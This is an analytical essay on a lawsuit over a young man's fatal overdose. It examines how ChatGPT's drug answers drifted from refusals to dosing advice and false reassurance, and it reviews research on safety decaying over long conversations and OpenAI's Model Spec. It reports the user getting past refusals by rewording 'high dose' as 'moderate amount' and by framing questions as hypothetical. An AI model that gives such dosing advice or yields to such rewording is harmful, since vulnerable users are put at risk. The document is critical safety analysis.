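He had probably been drinking before he asked the question. Dupré's account of the complaint gives that order, and a rough calculation supports it. PPC Land gives his weight as 236 pounds, from a chat five days earlier, and a man of that size would need about six standard US drinks to reach 0.125%. He could have drunk them all after midnight while feeling sick, but it seems more likely that he drank during the evening. The body removes alcohol at around 0.015 percentage points an hour, so if he stopped drinking before 12:21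 and lived for another three hours, his blood alcohol level when he asked the question would have been about 0.17%.

On that reading, his mistake was to take Xanax when ChatGPT's condition ruled it out, assuming he took it after the reply. He did go against part of the advice, but he would have been drunk when he read it, and the same reply included a dose. Insurance Journal's *California Suit Claims OpenAI Chatbot Gave Advice That Led to Fatal Overdose* (2026) avoids all these errors. It reports the family's claim that the chatbot encouraged Nelson to take Xanax for nausea caused by kratom, and that those drugs and alcohol together caused his death.

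### What the log can show about cause

The log is strong evidence that ChatGPT suggested, on the night Nelson died, that he take one of the drugs later found in his body. Several more steps are needed to show that the suggestion caused his death, and the evidence for some of them is missing.

Nobody has published evidence that he took Xanax after reading the reply. His question suggests that he had not yet taken any for the nausea. But he used Xanax often, and half of a dose of alprazolam, its active ingredient, is typically still in the blood after about 11 hours, so a positive test could partly reflect Xanax from earlier that day or the day before. The amount of Xanax he took is also unknown. He had a tolerance to it, and a person who is used to larger doses may find a small one disappointing and take more. According to the complaint, as quoted by Engadget, he died following the "exact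 medical advice GPT-4o had provided and approved". The published evidence does not show that he followed the advice exactly, and the alcohol is evidence that he did not.

If he sent any later messages, their times would show how long he stayed awake. A count of his remaining pills might show how many he took, if anyone knew how many he started with. There is no account of where he got the pills, which matters because counterfeit Xanax is common and may contain a different dose or drug.

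Even a complete record of the night would not show what he would have done after a different reply. He had Xanax within reach and had apparently mixed it with kratom before, so he might have taken it even if ChatGPT had simply refused to answer. But he asked first, which people don't usually do when they have made up their minds, and his chats contain many attempts to avoid an overdose. ChatGPT would have had a better chance of stopping him by telling him plainly not to take Xanax, and explaining that the kratom alone was reason enough, than by refusing to answer, though nobody can say how much better.

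Asked about lawsuits of this kind, John Wihbey, a professor of media and technology at Northeastern University, wondered what the "actual causal theory" was of how a technology had harmed a particular person. He told Northeastern Global News that "it is not that easy to prove that". In one respect it is easier to prove in Nelson's case than in many others, because ChatGPT named a specific drug and the toxicology report found it. But he had already taken the kratom, and probably the alcohol, before ChatGPT suggested anything, which makes causation harder to prove.

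The final reply may also have mattered less than the chats before it. When Nelson asked about his blurred vision on 17 May, he told ChatGPT that he didn't want to hear about the dangers because he didn't want to worry. ChatGPT mentioned that the drugs could be depressing his nervous system, but told him that what he felt was normal and "probably just a temporary side effect". The drugs wore off, so two weeks later he had recently survived the same combination and seen ChatGPT's reassurance turn out to be right.

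## How refusals gave way to dosing advice

In one conversation, ChatGPT first urged Nelson to get emergency help, then hours later reassured him about his blurred vision. Over the previous year and a half, its answers had shifted in the same direction, from refusing to discuss kratom to planning how he should take it. Press reports and accounts of the complaint give dates for fewer than a dozen of the drug conversations before his last night, so the record of that change has large gaps.

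### From refusing to comparing drugs

In November 2023, ChatGPT took four seconds to refuse Nelson's question about kratom, and he gave up 11 seconds later. From January 2024, according to PPC Land's account of the complaint, he asked about combining prescription pills, alcohol, nicotine and other drugs, often starting with "will I be ok if" or asking whether something was "safe to consume". ChatGPT kept refusing and, Engadget reported, also warned him in these early replies that drugs could seriously harm his health. The last refusal with a published date is from 9 April 2024.

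The next dated exchange is from 1 December, nearly eight months later. ChatGPT gave Nelson the pros and cons of using one drug to come down from another, in sections with bold subheadings. PPC Land does not name the drugs. A comedown is the low or restless period as a drug wears off, and people who take a second drug to get through it can end up with both in their bodies at once. The reply included the cons, so it was not simple encouragement, but in April ChatGPT had declined to discuss such things.

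ChatGPT still gave Nelson warnings. Engadget describes an undated excerpt in which it told him the dangers of taking diphenhydramine, cocaine and alcohol in quick succession.

OpenAI released GPT-4o during the eight-month gap. In June 2024, ChatGPT saved notes about Nelson that mention his drug use, so he was probably discussing drugs with it within weeks of the launch. No published reply from that summer or autumn shows how ChatGPT was answering him, so its answers could have become more permissive at once or over several months.

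### The question about lethal amounts

On 9 December 2024, Nelson asked how much Xanax and how many shots of alcohol could kill a 200-pound man with a fairly strong tolerance to both. He added, "please give actual numerical answers and dont dodge the question."

Nobody has published ChatGPT's answer to the message. SFGATE quotes the message as an example of Nelson ordering the chatbot around. Virdi uses it to illustrate how Nelson got past OpenAI's rules by making his questions hypothetical, but without the answer, it doesn't show that he succeeded. It does suggest that he expected ChatGPT to avoid answering, probably because it had done so before.

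Someone who asks how much of a drug would be lethal may want to stay below that amount or to reach it. Nothing published suggests that Nelson wanted to die, but he did not say in his message why he was asking, and a careful reply would have tried to find out. Giving a number would have been risky even if he was trying to stay safe. Tolerance varies and people have trouble judging their own, so a figure for a "medium strong" tolerance would have looked much more exact than it was.

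### From "high dose" to "moderate amount"

The exchange of 3 February 2025 is the clearest published example of ChatGPT changing its answer. Nelson asked whether he could safely combine a "high dose" of Xanax with cannabis, and explained that cannabis normally made him anxious. ChatGPT replied that it was not safe. After a short back-and-forth, he changed "high dose" to "moderate amount". ChatGPT then wrote, "If you still want to try it," and recommended a type of cannabis and an upper limit for the Xanax.

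In the passages SFGATE quotes, ChatGPT took Nelson's new wording at face value. Changing the answer was reasonable up to a point, because a smaller amount of Xanax is less dangerous. But "moderate" has no fixed meaning, especially for someone with a tolerance, and the new wording was no evidence that Nelson planned to take less. A pharmacist who had just heard a customer ask about a high dose would probably wonder whether the customer had changed the plan or only the description.

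### The kratom plan of May 2025

By the spring, Nelson's questions were about managing regular use. According to Engadget, ChatGPT told him his kratom tolerance was so high that even a large dose would feel muted on a full stomach. On 2 May 2025 the chatbot offered him two "tolerance reset" programmes, labelled "Taper (Safest)" and "Short Break (Painful but fast)".

Part of this advice was sensible, because gradually cutting down is standard for someone who depends on a drug. But its aim was to reset tolerance so that the drug would work again, whereas a doctor tapering a patient off kratom wants the patient to stop. A reset also makes it more dangerous to return to the old amount, because the body has lost some of its protection.

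ChatGPT suggested other substances to ease the withdrawal, including phenibut. PPC Land describes phenibut as a depressant that is not FDA-approved and can cause addiction after as few as three days of use. Someone who followed the taper would still have been taking kratom while adding a second depressant.

On 13 May, ChatGPT described how a Xanax high would unfold over time for someone of Nelson's weight and tolerance.

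Tech Justice Law says ChatGPT encouraged Nelson towards increasingly dangerous behaviour over "several months". The dates of the chats fit that account. ChatGPT openly cheered him on in the cough syrup chats, but in most of the others it helped with things he had already decided to do.

### The conversation of 17 May 2025

Four days later, according to the log, which SFGATE read, one of Nelson's friends used his account to ask about a possible "Xanax overdose emergency". The friend wrote that Nelson had taken 185 Xanax tablets the night before and now had a headache so bad he couldn't type. ChatGPT replied that he was in "a life-threatening medical emergency", that even a fraction of that amount could kill someone, and that he should get help.

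SFGATE calls the amount "almost unbelievably large". A person who swallowed that many genuine tablets would more likely be unconscious than complaining of a headache. The friend may have mistyped or exaggerated, or the tablets may have been counterfeits containing little alprazolam. ChatGPT could not check any of this, and its reply was right for the message it received.

SFGATE does not report that anyone sought help. Someone using Nelson's account kept asking about drugs for the next ten hours, and ChatGPT kept answering. It warned him that he was taking dangerous amounts, but it also told him how to lower his Xanax tolerance so that a single tablet would affect him strongly. This was bad advice because people who take benzodiazepines such as Xanax heavily can have seizures if they cut down too fast, and after their tolerance drops they can overdose on an amount they used to survive.

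In this conversation, ChatGPT also suggested Xanax for nausea from kratom. Some hours into it, apparently with both drugs in his body, Nelson asked about his blurred vision and told ChatGPT not to "get into the medical stuff about the dangers".

ChatGPT reassured Nelson on the condition that he had no flashing lights, full double vision or missing patches in his sight. Those symptoms are worth asking about when someone might have a detached retina or a stroke, but the main danger was to his breathing. The published part of the reply doesn't mention how sleepy he was, how he was breathing or whether anyone was with him.

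Craig Smolin, the toxicologist, told SFGATE that he would have refused to answer without discussing the dangers, and would have told Nelson that "the person's worry is justified". Nelson had asked ChatGPT to leave out information that was essential to answering his question, because whether blurred vision matters after kratom and Xanax depends mostly on what else the drugs are doing to the nervous system.

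The reply also doesn't connect the blurred vision with the overdose reported that morning or the night before, at least in the passages SFGATE quotes. The earlier messages were a reason for more caution than in a new chat, but ChatGPT's replies became less cautious.

### Whether the new model explains the change

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told SFGATE that the people who build large language models can't yet look inside one and find "the reason why it broke". Any explanation of Nelson's chats therefore has to come from the pattern of ChatGPT's replies.

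The family blames the switch to GPT-4o. Their complaint alleges that the model operated under new instructions on drug questions, which OpenAI had written into its Model Spec, the document it publishes on how its models should behave. The family also alleges that OpenAI knowingly weakened the guardrails, the Daily Journal reports.

The best argument for the family's explanation is that the change persisted across conversations. A new chat starts without the text of earlier ones, except for anything the saved memory feature adds. If ChatGPT had become less cautious only because conversations ran long, it should have become cautious again whenever Nelson started a new one. Something more lasting had probably changed by December 2024, and the obvious candidate is a new model with new instructions.

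But two dated refusals are weak evidence of how the older model behaved. In November 2023 Nelson gave up after one reply, so nobody knows whether that model would have kept refusing if he had argued. GPT-4o's first reply in February 2025 was also a stern warning, and it gave specific advice only after he persisted. Comparing a first reply from 2023 with a third or fourth reply from 2025 may exaggerate the difference between the two models.

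A better test would send Nelson's opening messages to both models many times, each time in a new conversation. No account of the case reports such a test. For now, the change of model is the best explanation for the long-term shift, but the chats can't show how much of the shift it caused. They also can't show that OpenAI knew the new model would answer this way. Proving that would take internal documents.

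OpenAI kept changing GPT-4o after its release. In April 2025 it withdrew an update that users had found too flattering, as Virdi notes. The kratom plan and the 17 May conversation both came after the withdrawal, so that update probably doesn't explain them.

### Rewording and repetition

In February, ChatGPT's answer changed when Nelson softened his description of the dose, which is direct evidence that rewording mattered. SFGATE also reports that he often presented his questions as theoretical or as mere curiosity.

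SFGATE calls this "manipulating OpenAI's rules", which is fair for some of the chats but makes the February exchange sound cleverer than it was. Replacing "high dose" with "moderate amount" takes no technical knowledge. People often rephrase a question when they don't like the answer, so a safeguard that doesn't hold up to rephrasing will fail often.

Some of the dangerous answers could have come from repeated asking, without any change in ChatGPT's behaviour, because its replies are partly random. If it gave a dangerous answer to one drug question in 50, a user who asked 200 would get about four on average. Nelson sent so many messages that a few such replies would be unsurprising, and reporters and lawyers would pick those out. Chance doesn't explain 17 May well, though, because SFGATE describes the answers becoming steadily more permissive over one conversation.

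### How earlier replies affect later ones

Each of ChatGPT's replies depends partly on its earlier replies in the conversation. Conversations in the text it learned from are usually consistent. If two people have been calmly discussing doses for an hour, one of them is unlikely to suddenly refuse to continue. Each drug question ChatGPT answers can therefore make it a little more likely to answer the next one.

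Refusal training works against this, but developers have mostly trained models on short exchanges. Salmani and Lewis (2026), in *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, tested three models whose weights anyone can download, in both short and much longer conversations. They used one harmful request for medical and dosing advice and another about building weapons. A second copy of each model played a user who kept pursuing the request, and a separate program, Llama Guard, labelled every reply safe or unsafe. For the short conversations, they had the model and the simulated user each write two versions of every message and followed all the branches. For the long ones, they sampled 2,500 conversations for each combination of model and request.

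These are the shares of safe replies to the medical request:

| Model | 1st reply | 6th reply | 51st reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B (OpenAI) | 90% | 46% | 28% |
| Llama-3.2-3B (Meta) | 100% | 43% | 22% |
| Gemma-4-26B (Google) | 85% | 38% | 15% |

All three models gave only safe first replies to the weapons request, but by the 51st reply the share of safe replies had fallen to between 36% and 44%. Most of that fall came within the first six replies.

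Over time, Llama Guard rated more of the simulated user's messages as safe, yet the model's replies kept getting worse. If each reply depended only on the latest message, the replies should have improved as the messages did. Salmani and Lewis suggest that the earlier requests and concessions were still influencing the model, though they caution that a message can look harmless and still pursue a harmful aim.

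No human checked Llama Guard's labels, and Nelson's conversations differed from these in important ways. The simulated user never changed the subject or gave up, and none of the three models was GPT-4o. *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026) cites work by Nicholls and colleagues in which five models behaved increasingly differently as a conversation went on.

### Reassurance as a kind of failure

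Studies of health conversations are closer to Nelson's case. In *The Slow Drift of Support*, Cheng, Kang and colleagues (2026) invented 50 patients with conditions such as panic disorder and addiction, and had GPT-5.2 play them in conversations of up to 20 turns with DeepSeek-Chat, Gemini-2.5-Flash and Grok-3. GPT-5.2 also judged whether the other models had crossed a line, for instance by promising that the patient would be fine or by taking on the role of a therapist.

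The models crossed a line in 87.3% of conversations when the patient followed a fixed script, on average at turn 9.21. When the patient instead adapted to each reply and pressed on any weakness, the share was almost the same, at 88%, but it happened sooner, on average at turn 4.64.

Those percentages are weaker evidence of decay than they look. Cheng and colleagues stopped each conversation at the first failure, and longer conversations give a model more chances to fail. Even without decay, a model with a 10% chance of failing at each turn would fail in about 88% of 20-turn conversations. Salmani and Lewis avoided this problem by measuring the share of safe replies at each point, including after earlier failures.

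The more useful finding for Nelson's case is that about half of the models' failures were false reassurance, such as guarantees that nothing bad would happen, while direct medical advice was much rarer. On 17 May, ChatGPT hedged its reassurance with "probably", so it might not have counted as a guarantee, but it was the same kind of mistake. A filter that looks for forbidden drug information could easily miss it, because a statement that a symptom will wear off contains no dose or instructions.

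*JMedEthicBench* (2026), a test of medical safety in Japanese, found that the median safety score fell over three turns, from about 9.5 to 6.5 and then 5.5. Models specially trained for medicine fell further, to below 4.0 by the third turn, so more medical training does not reliably prevent the decline.

### When longer conversations stay safe

Some models are better at staying cautious as a conversation continues. *The Psychogenic Machine* (2025) describes a simulated 12-turn conversation with a user who was becoming delusional about the chatbot. The model's warnings grew stronger as the user got worse, and at turn 12 it told the user to call emergency services "RIGHT NOW". Models that had intervened once generally kept intervening if the delusion continued. A model's earlier replies can evidently make it more cautious too. But in another of the study's conversations, a user was planning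 a cult disguised as a commune, and a model kept giving clear instructions as the plan developed.

This makes what happened on 17 May harder to explain. ChatGPT's first reply that day was a very strong warning, and consistency with it should have kept later replies cautious. The many ordinary drug questions that followed may have outweighed that warning, or the opening messages may have dropped out of the text the model could take into account.

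*Useless but Safe?* (2026) found that models became much more useful, with only a small rise in harmfulness, when simulated users explained over several turns that they had a harmless reason for asking. That is encouraging for people with good reasons to ask about drugs. But Nelson's stated reason was often true, since he did want to avoid an overdose, and it still didn't make the answer safe.

Long conversations also cause problems unrelated to safety. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), which examines real ChatGPT conversations that started well and went wrong, cites a finding by Laban and colleagues that models did 39% worse on average when the instructions for a task arrived over several turns. The apparent loss of caution may partly reflect a more general difficulty with keeping track of a conversation.

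### OpenAI's admission of August 2025

OpenAI described the same problem in ChatGPT less than three months after Nelson died. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), a blog post of 26 August, states that the company's safeguards work better in short exchanges and that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as a conversation gets longer. It gives the example of ChatGPT correctly giving a suicide hotline at first but, after many messages, giving an answer that goes against the safeguards.

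OpenAI's post is about people in mental distress and doesn't mention drugs or Nelson. It gives no figures for how often safeguards weaken in long conversations and doesn't explain why they do. OpenAI wrote that it had learned of the problem "over time", without saying when, so the post alone can't show what the company knew in May 2025.

Still, OpenAI's example closely resembles the conversation of 17 May, which began with correct emergency advice and ended with unsafe reassurance. As far as anyone knows, the model didn't change that day, so the launch of GPT-4o a year earlier can't explain why the replies got worse between morning and evening. Nelson's request to leave out the dangers explains part of the final answer, but not the earlier advice about tolerance. Degradation over a long conversation is the best available explanation for that day. It fits the February exchange less well, because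 that exchange was shorter and the rewording is enough to explain it.

OpenAI has since reported progress. In October, its *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) announced a 65–80% cut in responses that fell short of the company's standards. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported OpenAI's claim that the updated model was over 95% reliable in longer, harder conversations. Two days after the Scotts sued, OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) announced that safe responses in long conversations had improved by 50% in suicide and self-harm cases and 16% in cases of harm to others.

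The later figures must come from harder cases or a different measure, because a model that was already right 95% of the time could not improve by half on the same test. OpenAI did not publish the starting rates. The new work covered suicide, self-harm and violence, and the company said it might add biology and cybersecurity but did not mention drugs.

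## OpenAI's written rules for drug questions

SFGATE and the family's lawyers both blame OpenAI for the drug advice, but they disagree about its rules. SFGATE wrote that "none of this should have been possible" under OpenAI's rules, while the lawyers argue that the rules encouraged the advice. If ChatGPT broke a sound rule, OpenAI needed better training or stronger controls, but if the rule allowed the advice, even a model that followed it perfectly would have been dangerous.

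OpenAI's usage policies set out what people may do with its products. Its Model Spec describes how its models should behave.

### The usage policies

According to SFGATE, OpenAI's usage policies bar people from using ChatGPT for illicit activities, self-harm or tailored medical advice. These rules apply to customers, not to ChatGPT. Nelson may have broken them by asking for doses, but they do not by themselves make the model refuse to answer. OpenAI has used the policies to defend itself before, arguing that a user who killed himself after ChatGPT advised him had misused the product and violated its terms.

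OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec* (2024) illustrates how the company divides responsibility with the example of a shopkeeper who asks which shoplifting methods to look out for. ChatGPT should answer. If a thief uses the same answer, OpenAI regards that as "human misuse rather than AI misbehavior" and may act against the thief's account. This is reasonable when the user hides the purpose, but it is a poor defence in Nelson's case because he often told ChatGPT exactly what he was taking. No report on the case mentions OpenAI warning him or suspending his account.

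### The Model Spec of May 2024

OpenAI (2024) published the first draft of the Model Spec on 8 May, five days before it released GPT-4o. The draft sets out objectives, rules and defaults. Objectives are broad aims, such as helping the user and benefiting humanity. Rules are limits that users can't override. Defaults describe what the model should do unless a user or developer asks for something else.

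Under one rule, the model should not "promote, facilitate, or engage in illegal activity". That would cover taking Xanax without a prescription but not taking kratom, which federal law did not control. Under another, it must not encourage or enable self-harm, but Nelson was trying to avoid hurting himself.

The rule on dangerous information barred instructions for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. It otherwise favoured providing information that had reasonable uses or was easy to find online. A lawyer could cite this passage as evidence that the rules were permissive, though press accounts of the complaint don't mention it.

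The default on medical, legal and financial advice came closest to covering personal doses. Under it, the model should give people information "without providing regulated advice" and suggest a professional where appropriate. In OpenAI's example, a user asks why they get dizzy when they stand up. The approved reply explains common causes and when to see a doctor, while the rejected reply only gives a diagnosis. Telling a particular person how much Xanax to take for nausea goes further than that diagnosis. But because this was only a default, the draft left room for a user to override it.

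### "Inform, not influence"

According to PPC Land, the complaint relies on a different default. Under the heading "Don't try to change anyone's mind", OpenAI wrote that the model "should aim to inform, not influence". In the first example, a user believes the Earth is flat, and the model should state the scientific consensus and not press the point if the user still disagrees.

In an example from the same part of the draft, a user asks whether it is bad to take fentanyl twice a week. The approved reply describes the danger of overdose and addiction, mentions that fentanyl is often mixed with other substances, and suggests treatment, a healthcare provider or a support group. The rejected reply opens with "I cannot in good conscience endorse or encourage the use of fentanyl" and then calls regular use incredibly risky.

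The family is right that OpenAI applied this principle to drug use, but PPC Land's summary of the complaint overstates the principle as a "prohibition on persuading users away from drug use". OpenAI objected to moralising, but its example still required the model to explain the danger, and the approved reply steers the user towards treatment.

The word "preachy" comes from a separate passage of the draft on the style of refusals, which OpenAI wanted kept to one sentence, such as "Sorry, I can't help with that." A model could follow this instruction and still refuse every drug question Nelson asked. The Daily Journal reports the family's claim that OpenAI programmed GPT-4o to avoid seeming "judgmental" or "preachy", and that this led it to give detailed drug advice. The draft doesn't support the claimed link between avoiding that tone and giving the advice.

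Some of the quoted wording is also slightly inaccurate. The 2024 draft has "shouldn't judge the user or developer", while "judgmental" appears in the October 2025 version. PPC Land also quotes the complaint as alleging that OpenAI programmed the chatbot not to shut down conversations about drugs. The closest instruction in the draft, not to "change or quit the conversation", concerns users discussing their mental health.

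The passage doesn't cover personalised dosing for a user with a known drug problem. The fentanyl user in its example clearly has a serious habit, but asks for an opinion, and the approved reply contains no dose. The example also doesn't involve combining drugs or planning the next use.

Some of ChatGPT's replies to Nelson went against "inform, not influence". On 17 May 2025, it failed to inform him properly when it played down the danger to his breathing. It was also influencing him to take more when it encouraged his plans for cough syrup.

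A better argument for the family's side starts from OpenAI's plan to give the draft to people working on reinforcement learning from human feedback. In this kind of training, people rate a model's replies and the model learns to produce more of the kind they prefer. The rejected fentanyl reply contains the more emphatic warning. If trainers repeatedly marked down replies like it, a model could learn to soften its warnings as well as drop the moralising. This is plausible, but nobody has published the training data that would show whether it happened.

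In its announcement, OpenAI asked for feedback on this principle in particular, because it raised questions about a model's responsibility to avoid reinforcing misinformation. The company has since defended giving users wide latitude. *Our approach to the Model Spec* argues that if models chose which instructions to obey according to OpenAI's view of what is good for society, the company would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". That is a good reason not to lecture an adult about whether to take drugs. But whether Xanax is dangerous after a large amount of kratom is a medical question, which a model can answer firmly without taking a moral view.

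### Whether the draft governed GPT-4o

The timing weakens the complaint's argument. OpenAI wrote in the draft that it had "not yet used the Model Spec in its current form", so the published text can't have caused GPT-4o's behavior when the model came out five days later.

But OpenAI also wrote that parts of the draft came from documentation it had already used in training. If "inform, not influence" was one of those parts, trainers could have applied it to GPT-4o before the model's release. OpenAI also kept updating GPT-4o after release and could have used the draft to do so in time to affect the replies of December 2024 and May 2025. It has not released the training instructions, which would show whether trainers applied the rule.

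The draft was the first Model Spec that OpenAI published, though PPC Land calls it "updated" and attributes the April 2024 refusal to an earlier version. To show that OpenAI relaxed its rules on drugs, the family needs the internal instructions for both the older model and GPT-4o.

### The revisions of 2025

*SpecEval* (2025), a paper on whether models follow their developers' published rules, notes that OpenAI revised the Model Spec in February and April 2025. The company described the February revision as a commitment to intellectual freedom "without arbitrary restrictions", with guardrails to reduce the risk of real harm. Nelson's worst conversations took place while the April version was in effect. If the complaint uses the 2024 wording to explain those conversations, the family's lawyers need to show that OpenAI kept that guidance or that the model had already learned from it.

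| Version | What it added or emphasised | Nelson's dated chats under it |
|---|---|---|
| 8 May 2024 | No help with illegal activity; "inform, not influence" | Questions of December 2024; Xanax and cannabis, 3 February 2025 |
| February and April 2025 | Intellectual freedom, with guardrails against real harm | Kratom plan, 17 May conversation and last night |
| 27 October 2025 | No detailed steps for illicit or harmful activities | None; he had died in May |
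| 29 October 2026 | Five core values; guidance on context and memories | None |

The October version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) has much clearer limits. The model should not provide "detailed, actionable steps" for activities that are illicit or could harm people, which can include taking a legal product such as kratom. The model should also avoid "advice that if improper could result in immediate physical harm to an individual". Suggesting Xanax to someone who has just taken a large amount of kratom is a clear example. Both are "root" rules, which users and developers can't override.

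OpenAI placed the limit on regulated medical advice at the "developer" level, one step below its own system-level rules. A company building a medical product could change the limit, but an ordinary ChatGPT user could not override it by asking, which closed the gap in the 2024 draft.

The October version also has a rule against the kind of drift seen in Nelson's long chats. The model should not let its own earlier messages influence how it interprets higher-level rules, so having answered earlier drug questions does not justify answering another. In conversations about mental health, it should avoid "unrealistic reassurances" and should not recommend specific medication.

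Other parts of the rules would still be awkward to apply in a case like Nelson's. When a user's intent is unclear and nothing else bars an answer, the model should usually assume good intentions and help. It should never ask about intent to decide whether to refuse. Given Nelson's question about lethal amounts of Xanax and alcohol, the model would need to notice a possible suicide risk without first asking why he wanted to know. OpenAI tells it to respond supportively when the context strongly suggests a danger to life, but a question phrased as curiosity may give little sign of such danger.

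The rules also depend heavily on what users reveal. In one example, the model may calculate the volume of a spherical bomb for someone who only asks for that, but must refuse if the person says they want to buy enough explosives to build it. Applied to drug questions, this approach favours users who leave out their purpose over those who state it honestly.

These texts describe how OpenAI intends its models to behave. *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, which OpenAI published with the February 2025 revision, gave early results on how well models followed the principles and acknowledged room for improvement. In October, the company wrote that its models in public use did "not yet fully reflect" the Model Spec. It also warned that the public version might not include every detail, so OpenAI may have more specific instructions about drugs that outsiders haven't seen.

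### How safe completion handles a drug question

The October 2025 version mentions "safe completion" as an alternative to refusal. OpenAI introduced this training method with GPT-5 in August 2025, more than two months after Nelson died, so it can't explain the advice he received.

OpenAI's older training taught a model to either answer or refuse a request. That works reasonably well when the wording of a dangerous request shows the danger. The wording of drug questions often doesn't, because a nurse, a worried parent and someone planning to get high can all ask the same thing.

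Safe completion focuses on the reply rather than the request. During training, OpenAI scores the model's practice replies for safety and usefulness and multiplies the two scores, so an unsafe reply gets little or nothing, however useful it seems. To use invented scores from 0 to 1, a flat refusal might get 1 for safety and 0.1 for usefulness, for a combined score of 0.1. A reply that explains the danger without giving a dose might get 1 and 0.8, for a combined score of 0.8. Training then makes the model more likely to give the second kind of reply.

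On his last night, Nelson asked about using a small amount of Xanax for nausea from kratom. A model trained in the older way might treat this as a request about recreational drugs and refuse, so he would get no dose but also no warning about the danger. If the model treated it as an ordinary question about nausea, it might answer in full and include a dose.

With safe completion, the model should be able to answer the question with a clear no. It could explain that kratom and Xanax can both slow breathing and that alcohol makes this worse, then ask whether he had been drinking and whether anyone was with him. It could also tell him to contact a poison centre, and to call emergency services if he became hard to wake or his breathing slowed. This would help him more than a refusal, without giving him a dose.

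The method depends on the person or system that scores the replies. ChatGPT's answer that night looks like a bad attempt at a safe completion, since it gave a dose alongside its warnings. A scoring system that treated the dose as acceptable would have rewarded the whole reply. Flat refusals are less helpful but much easier to check for dangerous content.

When SFGATE asked about Nelson's death, OpenAI spokeswoman Kayla Wood wrote that the company's models were designed to respond by "refusing or safely handling requests for harmful content". That accurately describes OpenAI's written aim but doesn't explain why GPT-4o failed to meet it.

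### The rules in late 2026

OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list another revision on 18 December 2025. The notes for 18 August 2026 describe changes to the guidance on teenagers' relationships with chatbots, false premises in users' questions, and clarity about a model's limits. The guidance for teenagers would probably not have covered Nelson, who was already 18 when he first asked about kratom.

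The current Model Spec dates from 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that the company reorganised its guidance around five values. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) lists them as faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Minimising harm now includes considering the foreseeable consequences of a model's actions.

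The new structure probably doesn't change OpenAI's approach to drugs. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the old and new texts "philosophically and practically similar". He also complained that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so are little help with difficult cases. Many drug questions are difficult because a user may want both to stay safe and to get high.

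Anthropic, a rival developer, trains its Claude models on a written "constitution" of principles. *SpecEval* quotes its aim of making models "helpful, honest, and harmless", and describes OpenAI's rules as detailed guidelines with examples of good and bad replies. When an adult asks about kratom, a warning, a refusal and a factual answer could all seem to satisfy a broad aim like Anthropic's, so more is left to the model's judgement. OpenAI's examples make it easier to see when a reply has gone wrong, and they give the family's lawyers specific text to quote.

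OpenAI said that its current models did not yet fully reflect the October 2026 text and that it was exploring new training methods, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI重构AI模型指南* (2026), a Chinese news report based on Reuters.

The new section on context could matter most for someone like Nelson. It explains how a model should use earlier conversations and memories to understand a user's intentions and preferences. A model with a record of a user's drug problem could respond more cautiously, or it could treat the user's wish to keep taking drugs as a preference to satisfy.

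## What ChatGPT remembered about Nelson and what it lost from view

According to the family's complaint, ChatGPT saved a note in June 2024 that Nelson had a serious drug problem, almost a year before he told his mother. The complaint alleges that ChatGPT then used stored information about him to tailor its drug advice, while its earlier warnings were no longer in the text it was working from. Both could be true, because ChatGPT handles facts about a user separately from the text of a conversation.

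### How past text reaches a new reply

A language model doesn't change as someone talks to it. Information from earlier messages can affect a reply only if ChatGPT includes it in the text it sends to the model with the new question.

Two features bring in text from other conversations. One is saved memory, a list of short notes about the user, who could read and delete them. OpenAI's *Dreaming*, a post on the history of ChatGPT's memory, dates the launch to April 2024. Willison (2024) quoted OpenAI's instructions to the model in *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT*, a post on his programming blog. The model could send a note to a tool called "bio", and the note would appear in the "model set context" of future conversations.

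The other feature draws on past chats directly. OpenAI introduced it on 10 April 2025, about seven weeks before Nelson died, according to the forum post *ChatGPT can now reference all past conversations* (2025). That May, Willison wrote that ChatGPT seemed to keep a detailed summary of the user's conversations and insert it into each new one. OpenAI tells users in *How does “Reference saved memories” work?* that ChatGPT doesn't retain every detail. Paying subscribers had the full feature long before free users did, and press accounts of the case don't mention which plan Nelson was on.

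This simplified sketch shows the order of the text, using his last known question as the example:

| Order | Text sent to the model | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | OpenAI's general instructions | How to behave and which tools to use |
| 2 | Saved notes, and any summary of past chats | A note that the user has a drug problem |
| 3 | Earlier messages in this conversation | His message that he has taken kratom |
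| 4 | The new question | "Can xanax alleviate kratom induced nausea in small amounts?" |

The model writes its reply as a continuation of all this, though the user normally sees only the last two parts. Everything has to fit in the context window, the amount of text the model can take into account when it writes a reply. Developers measure the window in tokens, which are words or fragments of words and average about three-quarters of an English word. When a conversation outgrows the window, the software has to drop or shorten the oldest messages, or make the user start again.

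### The notes about Nelson

According to PPC Land, ChatGPT saved a note on 3 June 2024 that Nelson had a problem with several drugs, and another on 27 June that he was interested in drug use. IBTimes UK's *ChatGPT Told a 19-Year-Old How to Mix Drugs* quotes what is probably the first note as "a major substance abuse and polysubstance abuse problem". PPC Land uses "severe" instead of "major", which may come from the lawyers' summary or a different note.

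According to ABA Journal, the suit describes ChatGPT "updating its model set context". That phrase appears in OpenAI's instructions, so the lawyers probably found the notes in the log rather than inferring them from ChatGPT's behaviour.

The first note sounds like a diagnosis, but no clinician made it. Nobody has published the message that prompted it. According to OpenAI's history of the feature, saved memories relied on strong cues, such as a request to remember something, so Nelson may have described his problem plainly or asked ChatGPT to remember it. The complaint stresses that memory was on by default. The note was on his account for nearly a year before his last conversation.

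The OpenAI statements quoted in press accounts of the case don't mention these notes.

### What "100% full" means

SFGATE reported that by the time Nelson died "his prompt history was 100% full", and took this to mean that his earlier conversations heavily influenced ChatGPT's replies. OpenAI's help pages don't describe a "prompt history". SFGATE almost certainly meant saved memory, which has a storage limit. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* says there is no separate limit on what ChatGPT can draw from past chats. When the "memory full" message appears, users have to delete notes to make room for more, according to Pureinfotech's *How to free up memory storage on ChatGPT*.

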